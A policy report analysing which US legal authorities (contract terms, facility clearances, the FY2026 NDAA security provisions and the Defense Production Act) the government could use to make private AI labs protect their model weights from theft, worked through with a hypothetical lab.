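# Legal authorities the US government could use to impose security on private AI labs

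## What the government would demand, and why it needs a law to demand it

American artificial intelligence (AI) companies, usually called labs, build most of the world's leading AI systems and largely decide for themselves how closely to guard them. Federal law gives the government several ways to intervene: contract terms, the Defense Production Act (a Korean War statute on industrial mobilisation), classification, secrecy orders on patent applications, and export controls. Congress wrote none of these to make a company protect an AI model from theft, and how far the government can extend them became a practical question in 2026. In June, an export order took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). In November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman,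 Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must treat the security of the leading labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

### Model weights and the levels of protection

A thief would most want the model weights, the numbers an AI model learns during training. A developer starts with a network of mathematical operations, called the architecture, and feeds it vast amounts of data while a training program adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Anyone with the weights, the architecture, and enough computing power can run the model.

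*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why the file containing a model's weights is so valuable. Building a frontier model takes computing power, training data and improvements in method, and RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights doesn't need to repeat that work or spending. The thief still needs the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or usage limits. However, the thief doesn't get the developer's next model, or the people and computers that will produce it.

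Model weights take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave a network makes them slower to steal. Copying 2 terabytes out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. If hardware caps the outflow at one megabyte per second, it takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them cheap and very effective, while others thought them useless and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

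RAND grades protection by the attacker it should stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. SL3 is meant for criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 for most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 for most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level adds to the measures below it. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on output, occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors. At SL5, except in production use, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, behind eight independent layers of security and with protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret compartmented intelligence.

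The leading labs' positions on this scale are hard to establish. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said the information is not public and gave a personal estimate instead. The nearest substitute is a lab's description of the attackers it plans for. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025, it aimed them at criminal groups and other non-state attackers but not the most sophisticated state operations, which puts its target at that time somewhere near SL3. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, placed its imaginary leading lab at SL2 in early 2026 and at SL3 by the middle of that year.

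When RAND published its study in 2024, nobody could reach SL5, and RAND expected that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies. Researchers from that study have since called for a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for IFP, a think tank, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) offers a first set of requirements. Commercial interest alone may not be enough to get a lab to SL5, because the upper levels reduce productivity and a lab that adopts them alone risks falling behind rivals that do not.

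### Which laws the forecasts rely on

Two widely read forecasts describe the government locking down a leading AI lab, but neither names a statute that would force security measures on the lab against its will. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the measures come through a Defense Department contract, an "other transaction" agreement that is exempt from most procurement rules and carries DX, the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Officials later add security requirements to the contract, including clearances within two months for everyone who works on the models. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that they chose this type of contract for concreteness and are not confident in it. They name no authority for the later orders to restrict internet connections and wiretap employees. The scenario otherwise uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing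 power to the leading lab. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this would be a legal nightmare if the chief executives resisted, and that it succeeds in one ending partly because they do not sue. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, names no statute. Aschenbrenner expects something like defense contracting, a merger of labs that he calls "voluntary" in scare quotes, and a role for Congress, along with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work inside a secure facility.

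In both forecasts, the government relies mostly on the lab's consent where it would otherwise need a statute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which imagines the government running all development of human-level AI as a single project, suggests in a footnote that the Defense Production Act might provide the legal authority. If a lab refuses, a court will ask exactly where the authority comes from, and the leading case on that question dates from 1952.

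### Why the president cannot simply give the order

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a national steel strike hours away, President Harry Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman relied on no particular statute, and the government's lawyers instead cited the president's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. The companies sued, and on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against the government six to three.

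Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found neither source here. The president's command of the armed forces did not let him take private property at home to keep production going, and setting the rules for such takings was up to Congress. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, did allow the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government had not met those conditions and called the act's procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Congress had also considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947.

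Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Power is then at its greatest, because it combines the president's own authority with everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president must rely on independent constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may turn on events more than on legal theory.
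3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had legislated on seizures and had chosen other procedures. The Court adopted this framework in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) but cautioned that real cases fall along a spectrum. A president can win even in the third category, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), but that case concerned the recognition of foreign governments, not a domestic company's property.

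An order to secure model weights would face the same test. The government would have a stronger argument than Truman's lawyers in one respect, because theft by a foreign intelligence service bears directly on the president's military and diplomatic responsibilities, and presidents have some constitutional authority over access to the government's secrets. But the weights, like the mills, start out as the property of a private company on American soil. Congress has also legislated on industrial mobilisation, secret inventions and exports, and has attached conditions to each power it granted. A lab's lawyers would argue that an order which skips those conditions belongs in Jackson's third category. So the government needs a statute, and a loosely related one may not be enough. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to authorise an agency clearly before it claims a power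 of great economic or political significance.

### A test case: one lab, five demands

A hypothetical lab has 3,000 staff, 900 of them foreign nationals, and its best model is a single 2-terabyte weights file. The government makes five demands, and the lab's lawyer asks for the legal basis of each.

| Demand | What the lab would have to do | Power the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Report on security | Disclose where the weights are, who can reach them and what protects them | To obtain information |
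| House the weights in a hardened site | Move the file to a guarded site within 90 days | To direct property |
| Vet staff | Submit everyone with access to a government background check | To screen people |
| Bar foreign nationals | Keep the 900 away from the weights | To control transfers |
| Keep research secret | Stop staff from publishing or sharing key methods | To restrain speech |

No single existing power obviously covers all five demands. LawAI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviewed the powers that might support a national system to track and license advanced AI, and concluded that existing law could support parts of that system but not all of it. The five demands are narrower, but existing law could likewise support only some of them.

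Reporting is the lightest demand, because the lab can answer and carry on as before. Congress has given the executive branch broad powers to collect information from industry, including one in the Defense Production Act that LawAI says officials have mostly used to survey defence-related sectors. If a lab reports that hundreds of engineers can copy its model weights, the government still needs some other authority to make the lab fix the problem, because these powers only cover collecting information.

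The demand to move the weights comes closest to the steel seizure. The lab might keep legal title to the file, but it would lose control over where it stores and runs its main asset, and it could claim compensation for a taking under the Fifth Amendment. Finding a secure site would be harder than moving the weights, since 2 terabytes fit on a portable drive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites for running models under very strong protection and finds that engineers can build them with proven technology. It also recommends starting with detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that a 90-day deadline is realistic only if a suitable site already exists. These sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. A lab that sells its model to the public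 runs copies on many servers, so the order would have to specify whether it covers those copies or only the master file. An order covering every copy could shut down much of the lab's business.

The number of people the government would need to vet depends on how many have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab does not require direct access to the full weights, and that the strictest rules would affect only small groups (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025). A shorter list could be vetted sooner, which matters because a standard government background check can take months or even years. Even with a short list, the legal difficulty would remain. The government ordinarily investigates people as a condition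 of giving them something it controls, such as a federal job, work on a contract or access to its own secrets, and an engineer working on a private company's model has asked for none of these.

Unlike vetting, a bar on foreign nationals excludes people regardless of what a background check would show. Here it would remove 30 per cent of the staff from work on the weights. The loss could fall heavily on senior research, since AI Frontiers cites a measure by which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. The most direct legal route is export law, which restricts the transfer of technology rather than employment. If a lab in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer, export law can treat this as sending the technology to the engineer's home country, and can require a licence. The number of people excluded also depends on which rules the government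 uses, because export rules do not generally count permanent residents as foreign persons, while a security clearance normally requires citizenship.

The lab has its own reason to insist on a formal order here. Immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against protected workers, including refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If a lab excluded these workers at an official's informal request, they could sue and the lab would lack that defence.

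Keeping research methods secret is the demand least like guarding a file. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), these methods generally cannot be isolated as a single digital object. They are in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's memories, and a researcher could pass some of them to an outsider in a brief conversation. An order to keep them secret would therefore have to govern what researchers may publish, present at a conference or tell a new employer. Such an order would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech in advance, which courts almost always reject. Labs already hold their employees to confidentiality agreements, but a lab can waive those agreements when it wants to publish, so the government would need a power that binds the lab itself.

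## Facility clearances and security terms in government contracts

A 1993 executive order created the National Industrial Security Program to protect classified information held by contractors. The programme covers more than 12,500 company facilities in the United States, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. These facilities already accept most of what the government would demand of the lab. They report on their security, submit employees to background checks, keep sensitive work in approved areas and shut nearly all foreign nationals out of it. All of these companies joined to do government work, so whether the programme could help secure model weights depends on whether a lab wants such work too.

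### How a company gets a facility clearance

A facility clearance is a government finding that a company may have access to classified information. It covers the company and the people who control it, rather than a building. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), published in the eCFR as 32 CFR Part 117, contains the rules. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, administers them for an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of the government's classified contracts.

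A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the eCFR section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information to meet a government requirement. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide for defence employers, lists failure to show that need among DCSA's five main reasons for rejecting a sponsorship.

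Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to send its ownership charts, governance documents and forms, and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints and requests for background investigations. DCSA sends back about two thirds of the packages as incomplete. The company's senior manager, its facility security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all hold personal clearances. DCSA decides whether other people with power over the company need clearances too, and Jones notes that these can include a silent investor with a veto on the board. If DCSA agrees, the company can instead pass a resolution that bars such a person from classified information.

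The company must also disclose foreign ownership, control or influence. If a foreign interest could steer the company in a way that exposes classified information or harms the contract, the company remains ineligible until it satisfies DCSA that it has dealt with the risk. What DCSA asks for depends on the investor's power:

- If the foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution may be enough. The board certifies that the shareholder will not get classified information.
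- If the shareholder can have a seat on the board but does not control the company, the company may need a security control agreement, with at least one cleared American as an outside director.
- If the shareholder effectively controls the company, it may keep a minority voice on the board under a special security agreement, or hand its votes to cleared Americans through a proxy agreement or voting trust.

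An AI lab's customers may cause it more paperwork than its investors do. The disclosure form asks about agreements with foreign persons, and a lab that sells its model worldwide has many. At a March 2026 meeting of the programme's advisory committee, industry representatives complained that this question was so broad that companies spent months gathering details of irrelevant commercial deals (NISPPAC 2026, minutes).

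Even with a facility clearance, a company can keep classified material on its premises only after DCSA separately approves its storage areas and computer systems.

DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances and says that too many variables affect it. The last official average is in *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (Mudd, Johns and Wagner, 2020), a DCSA briefing for small businesses. More recent figures exist for other steps. ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's 2026 averages for individual employees, and the minutes of the March meeting give times for sites and computer systems.

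| Step | Most recent figure |
|---|---|
| Facility clearance | 180 days on average (2020) |
| Foreign-ownership mitigation | About a year (2020) |
| Top Secret clearance for one employee | 243 days on average (2026) |
| Secret clearance for one employee | 197 days on average (2026) |
| Accreditation of a secure site | 12 to 18 months, by industry's account (2026) |
| Authorisation of a classified computer system | 64 days on average (2026) |

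Only the last of these would fit the government's 90-day deadline for moving the weights. The two-month clearances in *AI 2027* would be about four times as fast as the current average for Top Secret. DCSA can shorten the wait by granting temporary access, normally for up to a year, to US citizens with nothing adverse on record. An official told the March meeting that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, although people who expect to fail may never apply. Vetting would therefore probably delay the lab's American staff but exclude few of them.

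Once a company is cleared, DCSA inspects it, generally every 12 or 18 months. GAO found that DCSA completed 4,634 inspections in fiscal year 2025 and had 815 security violations on file, mostly cases in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. The agency is short of inspectors. In 2023 it estimated that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 per cent of cleared companies as required, and its officials say that inspectors find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year an inspection is delayed. However, Jones reports that more than 99 per cent of the reviews DCSA rated in 2025 received a satisfactory rating or better. A satisfactory rating means that a company follows the manual, but it is weaker evidence that the site could keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services, as RAND's SL5 requires.

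If a company fails to meet security requirements, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts, or revoke it. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA invalidated 24 clearances and revoked none.

### Whose secrets the programme protects

The programme covers classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop for it. It therefore does not cover the weights of a model that a lab trains with its own computers, money and data. The rule lets a contractor send its own work to an agency and ask whether it should be classified, but the agency can classify it only if the government has some ownership or control of the information or had it produced.

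Controlled unclassified information, a lesser category, does not fill the gap. It covers sensitive material that agencies must protect but do not classify, such as some technical data in defence contracts. The regulation in the eCFR excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was created or held for one.

Even a willing lab could not use the programme to vet everyone with access to its weights. The rule requires contractors to request clearances for as few employees as the classified work needs, and forbids them to build up a "cache of cleared employees". Wanting background checks does not count as needing classified access, and Jones reports that DCSA discontinues applications made for that reason. To vet the engineers this way, the government would have to change the rule or give them classified work.

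A company can also choose not to join the programme. Part 117 applies to organisations that receive access to classified information, and it contains no procedure for enrolling a company that declines. A company already in the programme can ask DCSA to end its clearance.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which labs hold clearances, partly because the rule forbids contractors to use their clearances for advertising, though they may advertise jobs that require one. Labs have been more open about where their models run. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply a model for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That June, Anthropic announced that national security agencies were already using its Claude Gov models in classified environments. Arrangements like these apply government security rules to the copy of the model on a government or contractor system, and to any lab employees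 who handle classified information while supporting it. They do not extend those rules to the weights on the lab's own servers. The lab may not need a clearance if a cleared cloud company holds the contract and runs the copy, and no one from the lab sees classified information.

### What a defence contract can require

An agency that buys AI can make the security of the product a condition of the sale, in addition to requiring protection for its own secrets. LawAI considers conditions on federal funding one of the more promising existing powers over advanced AI. Congress used this approach in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025.

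Section 1513 of the act requires the secretary of defense to write a security framework for AI and impose it on contractors. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section's definitions cover any AI system the department acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it, including model weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms". The duties apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a "contract or other agreement" with the department. That wording seems broad enough to cover the "other transaction" agreement imagined in *AI 2027*.

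The framework must give priority to the most capable systems and scale protection to the harm that theft or tampering would do. At the strictest tier, contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal term for government systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. These systems range from highly secure intelligence networks to unclassified military systems, so the department could require something close to SL5 or much less and still meet the "similar" standard.

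These requirements would bind a lab only after the secretary amends the department's procurement rules or takes similar action, and the lab signs a contract that contains the terms. The section sets no deadline for the framework, but it requires a progress report to Congress in mid-June 2026. In Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, a law firm expects the department to add the requirements to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its existing scheme for checking how contractors handle sensitive data.

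A lab and the department could disagree about which weights the terms cover. Suppose the department buys a version of the lab's model for use on its own network. The department could argue that it has acquired the system, that the original weights are a component of its development, and that the lab must therefore protect them wherever they are. The lab could answer that the department acquired one version and has no say over the rest of the business. It could also point out that the section calls for requirements "narrowly tailored" to the technology in question. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the measure as concerning the department's AI systems, which slightly favours the lab, though a one-sentence summary would count for little in court. The department has the stronger argument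 on the definition, because Congress wrote "all associated components" and expressly included weights. The department can settle the matter by naming the original weights in the contract, if the lab agrees to sign it.

Congress also told the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. A lab could therefore argue against an isolated training network, which would slow its research. The section does not mention security clearances or citizenship. It expressly mentions risks from staff only for the Defense Department's own workforce, although a general instruction to cover theft and "all relevant aspects" of security might support some vetting of contractors' employees.

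Section 1512 concerns the Defense Department's conduct more than its suppliers'. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department must adopt a policy for securing the AI it uses against threats such as tampering and the extraction of models. It also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 and identify any further legal authority it needs. For fiscal year 2027, a draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

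*Wiley Updates DCSA and FOCI Handbook for 2025* (2025), from the law firm Wiley, explains that an earlier provision, section 847, extends foreign-ownership review to unclassified defence contracts worth $5 million or more. It adds that commercial providers are exempt unless a senior department official decides otherwise. A lab that sells the military its ordinary product might therefore escape the review, but it could not count on that.

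### A cleared annex for the lab

Suppose an intelligence agency wants the hypothetical lab's best model adapted to work with classified reports, and the lab agrees. The agency sponsors the lab for a facility clearance. The lab equips a separate building, gets approval for an isolated computer system there and picks 60 of its 2,100 American employees to work in the building. Based on 2026 averages, they would wait about eight months for Top Secret clearances, unless DCSA let them start on temporary ones.

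The lab then copies its 2-terabyte weights file into the annex, where the 60 engineers train the copy further on the agency's reports. The new weights would very likely count as classified, since contractors must carry a classification forward when they put classified information into a new form. The annex protects those weights, the reports and whatever the agency's analysts type into the model. The original file remains on the main training cluster, under the lab's own security. A spy who cannot get into the annex can still steal the original, which has nearly all of the model's general abilities but none of the agency's secrets.

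The 900 foreign nationals would keep working at the main cluster, but almost none could enter the annex. The rule allows a non-citizen limited access in rare cases, when the person has unusual skills urgently needed for a contract and no suitable American is readily available. That access does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not cleared for release to the person's country. The exception would not help here because the annex handles intelligence reports.

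To bring the main cluster under the same rules, the agency would have to pay for the training as a classified project, so that the weights were the product of government work from the start. The cluster would need approval, everyone with access to the weights would need a clearance, and the 900 would have to leave the project. The lab could not put the finished model on public servers while it remained classified. A lab that depends on commercial sales would want a very large contract in return.

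The security terms in section 1513 could cover the main cluster with less burden than a facility clearance, because they protect the weights without classifying them. The two arrangements compare as follows on the five demands.

| Demand | Cleared annex | Contract terms under section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on security | Inspections and reports on the annex | Monitoring and incident reports for systems the department acquires |
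| House the weights in a hardened site | The annex copy only | Possible for the original weights at the strictest tier |
| Vet staff | The 60 who need classified access | Not expressly mentioned |
| Bar foreign nationals | From the annex only | Not mentioned |
| Keep research secret | Work that contains classified information | Protection of methods against theft, with no express ban on publishing |

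The department could fill the gaps in the right-hand column by negotiating further terms. A promise not to publish certain methods would raise fewer constitutional problems than an order not to publish them, because the lab would have agreed to it in exchange for payment. A contract term barring foreign nationals would also give the lab a defence against discrimination claims.

### Refuse, ring-fence or leave

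The lab can refuse, because Part 117 has no penalty for a company that never joins and the duties in section 1513 apply only to companies that deal with the department. By refusing, the lab would lose its defence revenue and perhaps its influence over how the military uses AI, and a rival may take the work. The government might also retaliate by excluding the lab from other contracts, a separate form of pressure with its own legal limits. How much this threatens a lab depends on its customers. A lab that earns nearly all its money from businesses and consumers can afford to turn down a contract that would disrupt its main product.

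A lab could also put its government work in a subsidiary. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, notes that some companies set up subsidiaries exclusively for US government business and design them around the restrictions of classified work. DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary separately for clearances. If DCSA decides that the parent also needs a clearance, it must be at the same level as the subsidiary's or higher. If the parent doesn't need one, the subsidiary can have its own cleared managers and site while the parent keeps its foreign staff, investors and customers.

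Signing through a subsidiary might also limit what section 1513 can do, because the section places its duties on the company that makes an agreement with the department. If the subsidiary signs and the parent trains the model, the parent can argue that it has agreed to nothing. The department could easily prevent this before signing by refusing the deal unless the parent also accepts the security terms. If only the subsidiary signed, the department would have to rely on the subsidiary's promises about original weights that it may not control.

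Finally, a lab that already has a contract can give it up. It may owe damages if it stops before the work is finished, and its employees remain bound by the nondisclosure agreements they signed to see classified information. When the clearance ends, the lab must return all classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs, including any weights its engineers trained on the agency's reports. The lab would keep the original weights and could then decide for itself how to secure them.

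## The Defense Production Act: reports, priority orders and allocations

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can order a lab to accept a government contract that it could otherwise turn down. Congress passed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and later presidents have used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). President Donald Trump used it in June 2026 to rebuild weapons stocks after the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

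Congress has extended the act's reach by repeatedly widening its definition of national defence, which now covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. Officials could plausibly apply that definition to the security of a leading AI model. Section 705 would then let them collect information, and section 101 would let them put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate goods, services and facilities.

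### What a lab would have to report

Section 705, part of Title VII, authorises the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can also inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The information must help the government administer or enforce the act, but Congress has specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out these studies, and LawAI found that it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. In November 2026, Newsroom America listed a more typical survey, in which BIS and the Defense Department will ask roughly 500 manufacturing organisations what is hindering 3D printing for defence.

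President Joe Biden used section 705 more ambitiously in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. The order required Commerce to collect ongoing reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Companies had to report on their training runs and how they secured them, who owned and held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported the start of this scheme in January 2024. Commerce published no rule at that stage, so outsiders could not see exactly what it was asking for.

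BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports from any company planning, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule would also have covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. At 10²⁰ operations per second, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. After receiving a report, BIS could have sent the company questions, including about how it protected its weights, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule.

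Critics had disputed the order's legality from the start. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, opposed using the act for AI reporting and described it as a way to direct resources and raise production quickly when defence requires it. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, called the order overreach. LawAI judged two of the critics' arguments legally dubious: that the act is about production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. The wording of section 705 supports LawAI's view, since the section covers studies of industry and does not require an emergency.

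The critics' argument about duration is stronger. LawAI acknowledges that earlier surveys recorded an industry's state at one time, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. Even the surveys had troubled President George H.W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime intruded on the lives of business owners and workers. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

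Section 705 remains in force, and a 2012 executive order still delegates its powers to Commerce. BIS could therefore send the hypothetical lab a questionnaire about its weights without a new order from the president. A single survey of the leading labs would resemble the agency's usual work, so it would be harder to challenge than quarterly reports with no end date.

### Rated orders and the grounds for refusing them

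Section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, allows the president to require a company to perform a defence contract ahead of any other, and to "require acceptance and performance" by anyone capable of doing the work. It exempts contracts of employment, so the government cannot use it to conscript a lab's engineers.

An official attaches a rating to an order. A DO rating puts it ahead of all unrated work, and a DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders as well. The company passes the rating on to its suppliers, which must also give the work priority. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this power as the act's workhorse and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. Applied to an AI lab, it could simply give the military priority access to the same service that other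 customers buy.

A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Commerce's regulation, 15 CFR 700.13(c), allows refusal on several grounds unless Commerce directs otherwise. Three of them matter most to a lab:

- The buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".
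- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

A lab that sells access to its models could not use these grounds to refuse an ordinary request for access, but it could refuse to hand over a copy of its weights if it had never supplied one. The own-use ground would also protect a model that the lab runs only internally, which may well be its most capable. But Commerce can remove any of these protections by directing the lab to accept the order, and the lab would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize the directive.

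### The threat against Anthropic in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the department's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth had directed in a January memorandum that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Instead of invoking the act, the department later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a company's products from some federal procurement.

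According to Rozenshtein, the strength of the threat depended on what the department would have ordered. If it wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was asking for an existing product on new terms, because the model and its weights would stay the same. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. If the department wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions from the model itself, the order would look much more like a demand for a new product.

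The difference matters because the act does not clearly allow the government to make a company produce something it does not sell. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who wrote CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*. Baker found that agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) claim this power, but argued that Congress would need to state it clearly. The government has some support in the text, since the act defines services to include developing critical technology.

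Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because Congress had not granted the power. The FBI relied on an older law about court orders, which gave it weaker authority than the Defense Production Act would give Hegseth. For the milder demand, Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language on allocation arguably favours the government.

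Neither version of the threat would have made Claude harder to steal, because the dispute was about how the military could use the model. Anthropic remained responsible for guarding the weights.

### Allocation and its narrow scarcity limit

The allocation power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Commerce's regulations describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders. An allotment caps how much of a material, service or facility may go to a particular use. A directive requires a company to take or avoid specified actions, such as stopping production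 of an item or converting a facility to another purpose.

Few officials have used any of these powers since the Korean War. Baker describes the statutory wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". In April 2020, FEMA used allocation to stop companies exporting N95 masks and some other protective equipment without permission, a use that LawAI overlooks when it says nobody has used allocation since the end of the Cold War. This is a useful precedent for the government because it restricted what owners could do with their own goods. However, FEMA wanted to keep scarce masks for American users, whereas a lab's weights are valuable for other reasons and a computer can copy them at almost no cost.

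Section 101(b) requires a finding of scarcity only when the government would "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must then find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs for it without disrupting the market enough to cause appreciable hardship. In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes the requirement more broadly, writing that the president may not use Title I at all without this scarcity finding.

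A rated order to one lab would therefore need no scarcity finding. On a literal reading, an order allocating services or facilities would not need one either, because subsection (b) refers only to materials. Congress left that wording unchanged when it added services to the allocation power in 1991. Where the law does require a finding, the president can make it quickly, as Trump did for pandemic medical supplies in one sentence of a March 2020 executive order.

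Commerce's regulations set a stricter test than the statute. They permit allocation only if rated orders cannot meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. Commerce could amend that test, though it would ordinarily have to seek public comment first. If it ignored the test instead, a lab would have an easy argument in court.

### Can the act make a lab guard its own weights?

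A government lawyer would rely mainly on the words "upon such conditions". Suppose the military uses the hypothetical lab's model every day. The government could allocate a tenth of the lab's computing service to defence, on condition that the lab protects the weights behind that service. All the lab's running copies come from one master file, so the condition would have to cover that file, because anyone who stole it would have the military's model too. The lawyer could compare this condition to requiring an arms manufacturer to lock its warehouse.

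The government could also make the security requirement a term of a rated order, like the price and delivery date. It would then be requesting an existing product on new terms, which Rozenshtein considers easier to defend than demanding a new product. The lab might refuse because it has never sold access on those terms, but Commerce could direct it to accept the order. LawAI also cites guidance from the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body, that allows the government to use rated orders and allocations to protect against cyberattacks.

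The lab's best reply is that allocating something means deciding who gets it. In the Korean War, a factory that accepted rationed copper also accepted the conditions attached to it. Here the government would give the lab nothing, but would require it to guard a file that the lab created, owns and intends to keep. A rated order has a similar weakness, because the lab can answer the military's queries without moving the master file to a new site. The government would need to show that the move was part of the service it ordered.

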